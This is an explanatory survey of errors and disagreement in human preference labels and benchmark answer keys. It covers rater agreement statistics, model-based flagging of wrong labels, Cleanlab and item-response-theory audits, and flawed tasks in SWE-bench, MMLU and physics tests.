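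Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. The raters did not explain their choices, so the researchers had to infer the causes from the replies. They also sorted only the pairs on which raters disagreed. Many pairs that raters agree on must also differ in length, so the 38% doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, the kappa between them was just under 0.6.

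Raters are most likely to be wrong when a reply contains errors, because one rater may notice an invented fact that another misses. But they can be wrong in any category. For example, a rater who prefers the longer explanation of Schrödinger's cat may not have noticed that it is incorrect.

### Harm

Agreement about harm varies more between studies than agreement about helpfulness does. DICES, a 2023 dataset by Aroyo and colleagues of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, is at the low end. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), it has 123 ratings per item and an alpha of 0.24. If raters had two labels and called 30% of items unsafe, that alpha would mean two raters would agree on 68% of items, compared with 58% if they assigned labels randomly at the same rate.

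With this many ratings, a study can separate disagreement between individuals from uncertainty about the majority view. If 60% of people would call a reply unsafe, the majority in a group of three raters would call it unsafe only 65% of the time, compared with about 99% for a group of 123. The large group gives a reliable majority label even though two randomly chosen members would often disagree. It also gives a reliable estimate of the minority's size, here 40%.

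At the high end, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people score each reply for harm on a five-point scale, and reports an alpha of 0.799. For individual models, alpha ranged from 0.534 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.818 for GPT-4o. Claude's alpha may be lower because its scores varied less, not because its replies were harder to judge. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is small when nearly all the scores are the same. If the disagreement expected by chance for Claude was 39% of that for GPT-4o, the raters were equally consistent on both models.

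Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, pairs of raters labeled replies as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was only 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity. A rater can point to a sentence that recommends something dangerous, but whether "you're so brave" is kind or condescending depends much more on who reads it.

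A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed cases, labeling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate was 17.5% among the agreed cases and 23.6% overall, which implies that raters disputed roughly 27% of about 520 cases. Depending on this one person's labels, the overall harm rate could have been anywhere from about 13%, with every disputed reply labeled safe, to about 40%, with every one labeled harmful.

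Raters' demographics explain less of this disagreement than one might expect. In DICES, they predicted labels only weakly, though they were better predictors, especially age, in a larger dataset of toxic comments. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that groups differed on whether a model should gently redirect a user, refuse outright or give practical advice, but does not claim that demographics caused the difference. For generated images, *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave higher average harm scores than men.

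Groups of raters can differ on average even when most disagreement is between individuals within the same group. A project that recruits only young men may get a biased harm rate. Recruiting a balanced group would reduce that bias, but its members would still disagree about pity.

### Noise or variation?

Researchers disagree about what a dissenting label means. Some assume that each item has a true label and that dissent is mostly noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on training reward models, lists disagreement and subjective judgment among the causes of annotation errors. Others hold that many dissenting labels record real differences, which a majority vote discards.

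Reward models can learn even when some labels are wrong. Suppose reply A is better, but a random 30% of labels wrongly favor reply B. With enough labels, the reward model learns that A wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The wrong labels make this difference too small, but A still scores higher. *Beyond Binary Preferences* cites theoretical work showing that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data is well structured.

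Some evidence from human raters also supports this view. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing their comparisons of summaries, and the majority label of three raters matched the researchers' labels better than a single rater's label did. Discussion and additional raters would probably have helped less if the disagreements reflected lasting differences in taste.

This view works best for items with a checkable answer, but even there raters' errors must be random. If 70% of raters prefer B because it sounds confident, the same calculation gives B a lead of 0.85, and more labels only make the reward model's estimate of that lead more precise. In the experiment with Python programs, raters agreed with each other far more than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Such items do have a true label, but a majority vote can't be relied on to find it, so tests,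 sources and experts are more useful.

The clearest case of raters disagreeing without either being wrong is a question with two defensible answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A person from Sabah may well consider 1963 the better answer. Training on the majority vote would teach the model to treat one of the two dates as wrong.

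In one study, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about local and often value-laden matters. Three of them saw each prompt and marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies each won majority approval. The researchers take this as evidence that several answers can be valid from different cultural perspectives.

However, participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The 79% is therefore not evidence that different perspectives lay behind the approvals. People can also accept two replies and still all prefer the same one. The written justifications are stronger evidence, since some participants explained a rejected answer's merits in terms of local practice or culture. Chua and colleagues are still right that recording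 only the winning reply leaves out how many others people would have accepted.

The 39% of MultiPref pairs with diverging preferences is also weaker evidence that raters' tastes differ than it may seem. Suppose four raters with identical tastes judge each pair, and each has an independent 16.8% chance of error. Any two of them would agree 72% of the time, but at least one would dissent on 52% of pairs, so random error alone could easily produce that much divergence. Random error is harder to accept as an explanation for the pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

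If differences between raters matter, a reward model should at least be able to identify pairs of replies that divide them. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted about as clear a winner when raters diverged as when they agreed. They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply. Given one pair with strong preferences on both sides and one without, these models picked the divisive pair 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them predicted raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. But hard items would produce predictable disagreement even if all of it came from mistakes, so these results don't show whether the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

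A practical compromise is to remove only comparisons whose preference and quality labels contradict each other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards a comparison if the chosen reply has a lower quality label than the rejected one, but keeps cases where one annotator calls the rejected reply "normal" and another calls it "bad". This filter is easy to apply, but it can't catch a rater who consistently prefers a false answer or identify which of two contradictory labels was the mistake.

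Ghafouri and colleagues criticize both those who combine raters' labels into one answer and those who want to preserve the variation. They argue that RLHF rests on three assumptions: that raters have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Supporters of preserving variation usually challenge only the last assumption. If raters have no opinion about a routine greeting, a majority vote can't find a true label, and there is no minority view to preserve.

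The evidence is clearest that careful raters want different things when they disagree about length, format, poems or underspecified requests. It favors treating disagreements about greetings, or from careless clicks, as noise. The same goes for factual questions, provided that the project checks for mistakes that raters share. Refusals and subtle harms are the hardest cases because the company must settle the disagreement. Its model has to either answer a question about disciplining a pet, for example, or decline. Once the company has written a rule, a label that breaks it is an error, but the original votes are still worth keeping because they show how many people would have wanted a different rule.

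## Using models to find wrong labels in preference datasets

Checking labels by hand is slow, and the public training set of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data has 160,800 comparisons. Researchers therefore use models to pick out labels that look wrong. The method varies, but it usually goes like this:

1. Obtain one or more reward models, either by training them on the dataset in question or by borrowing models that somebody else trained. Training on the same data works only if most of the labels are right and the mistakes follow no pattern that the model could learn. Borrowing assumes that the other model's raters had similar standards, and that the model has not already seen these labels.
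2. Score both replies in each pair and subtract the rejected reply's score from the chosen one's. A difference of −2 means that the model gave the rater's choice only a 12% chance. Treating this as a sign of rater error assumes that the model can judge this kind of pair.
3. Average the differences from several models, or let the models vote. This helps only if they make different mistakes.
4. Flag the pairs below some cutoff, such as the lowest 20%. A fixed percentage can't serve as an estimate of the error rate, because the researcher chose it.
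5. Have people check a sample of the flagged pairs, and ideally some unflagged ones too, without knowing which are which. The checkers have to be more reliable than the original raters.

Studies often skip the last step. Without it, a flag shows only that a model disagrees with a label.

### Flags from ten reward models

Even a perfect reward model's predictions would differ from the label of every rater in the minority, and on matters of taste those labels would not be errors. When students judged the Anthropic data again, pairs of students agreed on 72% of the comparisons where both had a preference. At that rate of agreement, the model's predictions would differ from 17% to 28% of the labels. At the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, they would differ from 25% to 37%.

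*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used ten reward models trained on the Anthropic data to separate wrong labels from ambiguous ones. For each pair, it averaged the ten differences in score between the chosen and rejected replies. A clearly negative average suggests a wrong label, an average near zero suggests an ambiguous pair, and a large positive one suggests a clear choice. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average, a share that ordinary disagreement between raters could produce.

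The researchers then compared the original labels with GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the labels where the average was lowest, 54.4% where it was near zero, and 95.6% where it was highest. The middle figure is close to chance, which fits the idea that these pairs are ambiguous.

The 16.4% applies only to the most extreme pairs in the 25% with a negative average. If GPT-4's agreement with the raters rises steadily from 16.4% to 54.4% across that quarter of the data, GPT-4 and the reward models would both disagree with the rater on about 65% of those pairs, or roughly 16% of the dataset. Some of those raters surely made mistakes, but others may have had an unusual preference, and GPT-4's judgments don't distinguish between the two.

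### Where the 38.97% comes from

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published much more varied estimates of noise:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
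| Anthropic helpful-harmless | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The last column is the number of flagged samples divided by the total. The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. Roughly, Cleanlab calculates the classifier's average confidence in each label across the samples that have it, then flags a sample if the classifier's confidence in a different label is at least that label's average. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flags, so their figures measure how often a classifier confidently predicts a different label, not how often the original label is wrong.

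The method has a further problem with the Anthropic data. Pan and colleagues model one reply at a time, and their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of comparisons in the public training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into one sample labeled as chosen and another labeled as rejected. But whether a rater chooses a reply depends on the alternative. The evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin should be chosen over the magnet story but rejected in favor of "it explodes", so a classifier given only the evasive answer can't determine which label is right.

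This alone can produce a high estimate. Suppose that the quality of replies follows a bell curve, that raters always choose the better reply, and that a classifier knows each reply's exact quality but not the alternative's. Its best strategy is to guess "chosen" for every reply of above-average quality. If the two replies in a pair are no more alike than replies to different prompts, the classifier is wrong on 25% of samples. If their qualities correlate at 0.5, it is wrong on 33%, and at 0.8 on 40%. Every human label in this example is correct. (Cleanlab's rule is stricter than counting every wrong guess, so this doesn't reconstruct the 38.97%, but it does show that such a figure needs no rater errors.)

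The 47.77% for Stanford Human Preferences is even weaker evidence about people who rate model outputs, because that dataset infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments that other people wrote. A classifier that found no connection between the comments and their labels would produce a figure near 50%.

HelpSteer's labels suit this method better because raters scored each reply separately, and Cleanlab flagged only 3.58% of the samples. However, Pan and colleagues reduced the scores to two labels for their experiments, and their published results imply that one label covered about 90% of the replies. If they ran Cleanlab on the same two labels, the doubtful labels could be concentrated in theAI replies with the rarer label, where the 1,013 flagged samples could make up as much as a third.

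### What human agreement can support

The 38.97% is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers. But the two figures measure different things, and neither is an error rate, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one.

Raters agree too often for an error rate of 39% to be likely. Under the earlier assumptions, raters who are wrong that often would agree on 52% to 61% of comparisons. The students agreed on about 72%. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63%, which is closer, but their sample was probably harder than average.

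Raters could agree 72% of the time and still have an error rate of 39% if many pairs fooled most of them. But a classifier trained on their labels would learn the same mistakes and tend not to flag them. If every pair has one better reply and few pairs fool most raters, human agreement better supports an error rate of about 17% to 28%. The rate would be lower if many of the disagreements are about taste.

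### When stronger models fail an item more often

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels by testing 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks test how well reward models and language models judge pairs or sets of replies, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions.

Item response theory comes from research on human exams. It estimates the test taker's ability and the properties of each question together. The version used here gives the probability that a model picks the benchmark's answer as

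P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability of giving the benchmark's answer changes with ability. The floor c is that probability for very weak models, which may be guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability for extremely strong ones. On a hard item with a correct label, weak models guess and strong models mostly succeed, so the curve rises toward 1. If the label is wrong, the strongest models should give the benchmark's answer least often.

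Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. They then fitted two curves to each item, one with its ceiling fixed at 1 and one with its ceiling fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fit the answers better. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they analyzed, or about 5%.

A falling curve doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The item may have two defensible answers, or it may mislead strong models while weak ones guess. The method flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions whose answers two experts had confirmed. Land and Bikel treated these six as false alarms, though they did not check the science. They describe flagged items as a queue for review, not as corrections.

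### How the audit checked its flags

Land and Bikel tested the method by giving GPT-5.4 each item with arguments from up to three models that supported the benchmark's answer and up to three that supported the main alternative. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. By GPT-5.4's judgments, about 700 flagged items and 550 unflagged items were mislabeled or subjective, so the method found a little over half of them.

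Land and Bikel's main result is 95% precision for the 200 highest-ranked items, calculated after leaving out items that GPT-5.4 classified as subjective. It therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the first 200 flags were wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the benchmark's answer, reached 91.5% on the same measure.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking, so its answers had little influence on the flags. But the other 113 models may share its preferences, in which case GPT-5.4 would approve flags that resulted from them. This makes the human review more important. Land and Bikel read every item above a higher cutoff, except those in GPQA. They confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes agreed with the benchmark's label on items that were subjective.

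### Which wrong labels recur

Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules, not raters. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, takes a good reply and a flawed one and rewrites each in three styles. Its hard version pairs the shortest form of the good reply with the most elaborate form of the flawed one, to test whether style affects a model's choice. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items analyzed, the highest share of any group.

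In one of these items, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. Shortening reduced the supposedly better reply to a single sentence that restates the task, removing everything that had made it good. The other reply contains a working program.

Other errors came from tests that missed a bug. In one case, a JavaScript function had to return two counts, but the solution marked as correct used a syntax that returns only the second. The newer benchmarks had also copied wrong answers from earlier question-and-answer benchmarks. Some items had no single best answer, including a pair of Rust functions identical apart from the text around them.

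We can learn little from these results about how often human raters are wrong, because many of the labels came from unit tests, language models or fixed rules. The closest exception is the chat portion of RewardBench, which was drawn from existing human preferences and then filtered by hand. The method flagged 26 of its 196 items, or 13%. It may have missed some errors, and some of the flags may be mistaken or reflect differences in taste.

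### Shared mistakes and different tastes

A reward model trained on raters' labels can find occasional mistakes, but it will tend to agree with mistakes that most raters make. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one better reply. Raters label 85% of the 800 ordinary pairs correctly, but only 20% of the 200 misleading pairs, such as those with a confident falsehood. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority's choice will flag the 120 wrong labels on the ordinary pairs. On the misleading pairs, it will flag the 40 correct labels and miss the 160 wrong ones.

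| | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 720 | 280 | 28% |
| Flagged pairs removed | 680 | 160 | 19% |
| Flagged labels flipped | 800 | 200 | 20% |

Both treatments lower the error rate. But they also leave every label on the misleading pairs favoring the false reply, whereas a fifth of those labels had favored the true one before. A reward model trained on the cleaned data would therefore favor the false replies more strongly.

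A model trained on other data may avoid these mistakes but add its own biases. If half of all pairs are matters of taste, and raters split evenly between long and short replies, a model that always picks the longer one will flag half the labels on those pairs. That is 25% of the dataset, even though none of those labels is wrong.

Language models can all reject a label that isn't clearly wrong. In their audit, Land and Bikel set aside 27 items on which every language model in the panel, apart from the dedicated reward models, had rejected the benchmark's answer. After reading them, they judged 22 to be mislabeled and five subjective. In three of the five, both replies solved a mathematics problem correctly, and the main difference was that the one the models preferred had more elaborate mathematical formatting.

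Even some of the 22 depend on what a rater values. In one, the user asked for a Java program that recognizes powers of three. The benchmark's preferred reply contained no code. The other had a working program but wrongly described 1,162,261,467 as 3^20 instead of 3^19. Land and Bikel reasonably preferred the program, but a rater told to penalize every false statement might not.

Borrowed models may also have been trained on the labels they are supposed to check. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It had trained on about 40 million pairs from public preference datasets. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been accidentally exposed to the benchmarks or tuned too closely to them, but they could not inspect the training data. A model like this would leave many wrong labels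 in place if researchers used it to clean a dataset.

### Does removing or flipping the flagged labels help?

When OpenAI filtered out doubtful labels from its summary data, its reward model generally got worse. Later experiments had mixed results. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, flipping the 20% of labels that ten reward models most strongly contradicted improved results on a validation set. The flipped labels were therefore more useful than the originals for predicting the validation labels, but they were not necessarily right.

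*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also used Anthropic's data. It found that reward models learned faster and generalized better from the half of the pairs that were easiest to fit than from the hardest half or the half whose fit varied most during training. The hardest half must contain many correct labels as well as errors, so this result doesn't justify discarding that half.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, ran the broadest comparison, with 13 cleaning methods and four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, mainly with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning then scored the trained models' replies. The table shows how much cleaning changed the average score, for some of the methods:

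| Method | Treatment | Anthropic | HelpSteer2 | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of six borrowed reward models reject the label | Remove | +1.29 | +0.33 | +2.16 | +0.14 |
| | Flip | +1.01 | −1.05 | −3.14 | −0.08 |
| All six reject it | Remove | +0.28 | −1.30 | −3.05 | −0.06 |
| | Flip | +0.84 | −1.14 | −3.12 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o rejects it | Remove | +0.11 | −0.85 | +0.61 | +0.08 |
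| | Flip | −0.24 | −1.21 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Reward models trained on the dataset reject it | Remove | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.16 | −0.22 |
| | Flip | −0.75 | −1.30 | −0.19 | +0.01 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | Remove the rest | +0.72 | +0.01 | +0.72 | −0.11 |

The original scores ranged from 4.1 to 6.5. Removing flagged pairs raised the score in 11 of 16 cases, while flipping their labels raised it in only 3.

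If the flagged labels were mostly wrong, flipping them should have helped. Flipping clearly helped only on Anthropic's data, and only with the six borrowed models. This is some evidence that many labels in the Anthropic data are wrong, at least by the standards of current reward models.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of these pairs were labeled correctly, and a greeting with two adequate replies may have no correct label. Removing such a pair does little harm, but flipping its label can make a correct label wrong.

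Much of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts rather than better labels. The method in the last row of the table keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the rater's choice of reply. It still gained 0.72 on Anthropic's data, a larger gain than three of the four methods that remove suspicious labels.

Individual results also look unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject roughly halved the score, but removing the larger group that most of them reject, which includes those same pairs, raised it by a third. The table of results gives no margins of error, so we can't tell whether this reflects the data or an unlucky training run.

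The gain from majority voting is more dependable on Anthropic's data than on HelpSteer2. On Anthropic's data, Yeh and Li found a gain with all five base models they tried, ranging from 0.66 to 1.42 points, and with all eight training methods. On HelpSteer2, the same cleaning lowered the score for three of the five base models and made almost no difference for a fourth. NVIDIA had already removed many disputed labels from that dataset, which may have left less room for improvement.

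A reward model used to score the results may share the preferences of the models that cleaned the data, even if it took no part in the cleaning. Yeh and Li therefore also had GPT-4o compare replies to 200 prompts. Models trained on data cleaned by majority-vote removal won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties inflates these figures. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each win or tie 62.5% of the time. GPT-4o's comparisons and the reward scores also sometimes conflict. On Anthropic's data, one method that removed pairs had a win-or-tie rate of 73% but lowered the average reward.

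Pan and colleagues also report improvements, but they tested how well their training method handled labels they had flipped themselves. With 20% of labels flipped, the method's average squared error was about a quarter lower than ordinary training's on HelpSteer (0.063 against 0.083) and over a third lower on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.057 against 0.089). They did not run this test on the Anthropic or Stanford data, where their noise estimates were highest. Artificial flips are useful because researchers know which labels they changed, but flips made at a set rate don't imitate raters who all believe the same confidently stated mistake.

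Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many errors a cleaning method finds or how many correct labels it discards. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. Researchers could verify many of the labels for factual questions, code and mathematics by checking sources or running tests.

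## Wrong answers in benchmark answer keys

Writing an answer key takes the same kind of judgment as rating a reply, but the key is used to score every model that takes the test. Benchmark builders often take more care with a key than companies take with a preference comparison. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, three experts independently reviewed each task. Errors in a key are also easier to prove than errors in a preference rating, because most test questions are supposed to have one right answer.

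Wrong keys also distort measurements of raters, because in experiments with known answers, raters are counted as wrong whenever they contradict the key. Suppose raters choose between two labels and mislabel 10% of items, and the key is independently wrong on 5%. Raters then contradict the key on 14% of items, made up of 9.5% where only the rater is wrong and 4.5% where only the key is wrong.

### Wrong answers, unclear questions and faulty graders

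When a model's answer doesn't match the key, the model isn't always at fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists look for the cause of such mismatches on six physics tests. Their examples include three other causes:

- **The stored answer is wrong.** A question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The stored answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative, and the key must be wrong. The person who wrote it had the right formula but slipped in the final arithmetic, which should give 2 − √2.
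- **The question has no single answer.** CritPt, a test of research-level physics, asks for the lowest energy of a model of magnetism without specifying which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.
- **The grader rejects a correct answer.** A question in PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered P/(3√6), and the key said √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compares the form of the two expressions and gave the answer no credit.

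A wrong stored answer is clearly comparable to a rater's error, but an unclear question may not be, because its writer may have had a good answer to the question they meant to ask. Ansari and colleagues count wrong answers and unclear questions together as "benchmark errors", so their totals don't show how many stored answers were wrong.

A correct answer can also become outdated. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, had one language model look for errors in English question sets and another check its corrections. They found 221 errors, including 134 in the Web Questions set (13.4% of that set). Most errors were outdated facts, such as a country's former capital, or keys that accepted too few answers, such as only one official language of a multilingual country. Reasoning tests had almost no errors. Because language models did all the checking, the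 13.4% figure is less certain than one from human experts would be.

### Which questions the auditors check

Audits rarely cover a whole test, and what we can conclude from one depends on how the auditors chose their questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 100 of them are flawed:

| Questions checked | Flawed questions found | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | About 20 | About 10% of the test is flawed, give or take four points |
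| 80 that a program flagged | 60 | At least 6% of the test is flawed |
| 150 that a model failed | 90 | 60% of the model's failures involve a flaw, and at least 9% of the test is flawed |

The minimums are valid only if the auditors are right about the flaws they confirm. Auditors can also miss flaws because they check only questions that were flagged or that a model failed. If a model has memorized a wrong answer, or makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, its answer is marked correct and the auditors never look at the question.

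The share of failures that involve a flawed question also depends on how good the model is. Suppose 10 of 100 questions are flawed. If a model fails all 10 and 40 sound questions, 20% of its failures are on flawed questions. If a better model fails the same 10 and only two sound questions, the share is 83%. An audit of a 2026 model's failures will therefore tend to find a higher share on flawed questions than an audit of an older model's failures would.

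### Programming tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code, but not the tests that grade its solution. To pass, it has to fix the problem without breaking anything else that the tests cover. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, which works out to 82:

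- In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A working solution that calls the function something else fails.
- In 26, the tests checked features that the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
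- The other seven had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which made up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, so the audit shows that at least 0.276 × 0.594 = 16.4% of the whole set is flawed. The true share depends on the 362 tasks the engineers did not audit. If 5% of those are also flawed, for example, the total is 20%.

Many of the flaws in the unaudited tasks probably make those tasks easier, as when a test accepts a broken solution. A model would usually pass such a task, so it would not qualify for this audit. These flaws raise models' scores, while the ones OpenAI found mostly lower them.

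Models may be able to score above 83.6%, which would be the limit if all 82 flawed tasks were impossible. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that has seen the original solution can meet requirements that the description leaves out. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

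OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the test) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

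Nobody appears to have given the other 445 tasks the same review, so the review gives only a minimum. That minimum is 34.1% if the engineers were right, which would make the 30% too low, and 27.4% if the agents and researchers were right.

Models can pass some tasks that are broken in this sense. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those percentage points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. On other broken tasks, the models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

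Most of these flaws come from how benchmark builders reused the tests, and have little to do with programmers misjudging code. Project maintainers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the person who proposed it. The tests were therefore unfair for grading people or models who had not taken part in that discussion.

### Image, text and sound labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used the statistical method behind Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels, then showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, workers saw only a sample of the flagged items.

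On average, workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, which gives an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches). The three text datasets had rates of 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews.

Many of these supposed errors were unclear items rather than wrong labels. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. But most workers agreed on the method's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of them. In another 597 images, they saw both the original object and the suggested one. For film reviews, workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 rejected labels. The share of film reviews with a clearly wrong label is therefore closer to 0.7% than to 2.9%.

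Relying on crowdworkers also weakens the claim that these rates are minimums. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of misjudging a correct label, at least three of the five will reject it 16% of the time. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that some corrections are wrong even when all five workers agreed.

### MMLU

Students compiled MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from material freely available online. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. Because the questions were chosen at random, this is one of the few audits that can be used to estimate an error rate for a whole test.

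More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled questions had an error, but the estimate for the full test is 6.49%. The two figures differ because the sample has the same number of questions from every subject, while the full test has many more from some subjects than from others. Weighting each subject by its size gives the lower figure, so the larger subjects must generally have had lower error rates.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. Wrong answers in the key account for 30 percentage points of this according to the paper's text, or 33 according to a caption. Either way, a little over half of the flawed virology questions had a wrong answer in the key, and the rest were mostly unclear or had several correct options. More than 20% of the questions on logical fallacies and college chemistry had errors.

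Many of the mistakes seem to have happened when people or programs copied questions from their original sources:

- In college chemistry, a question that ran over several lines could lose its last line to option A, which pushed the real option D off the list.
- Some questions lost their correct answer, perhaps when somebody cut five options down to four.
- An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which it doesn't include.
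- In formal logic, one key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means exactly the same thing. Gema and colleagues could not find out why.

Other cases involved real disagreement. One question is about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, and two reputable sources give different answers. Many law questions are based on American law but don't specify it.

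Gema and colleagues argue that these errors change how models rank. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from 16th to first in virology when they counted only sound questions. That overstates the change, because the original ranking included many more models than the new one, which covers ten. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B was originally eighth. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, and the published scores match 40 correct answers for the four models tied for first and 39 for the three tied for fifth.

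In another example, GPT-4's score on human sexuality questions fell from 0.91 on all questions to 0.43 on the sound ones, probably because of a scoring problem. Removing flawed questions could cause a drop that large only if most of the questions were flawed, and this subject isn't among those with an error rate above 10%. The scoring program required an exact match, so a change in how GPT-4 formatted its answers could have caused the drop.

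Some models matched the answer key at least as often on flawed questions in law and formal logic as on sound ones. They may have memorized the key, in which case an audit that checks only answers marked wrong would miss these errors in the key.

### Labels for factual consistency

Most answer keys are for questions that a person could answer without seeing a model's output. Labeling the datasets in the TRUE benchmark is closer to what raters do. Each item pairs a source with another text, and the label records whether the source supports that text. In MNBM the texts are summaries and in BEGIN they are replies in a conversation, mostly written by earlier language models.

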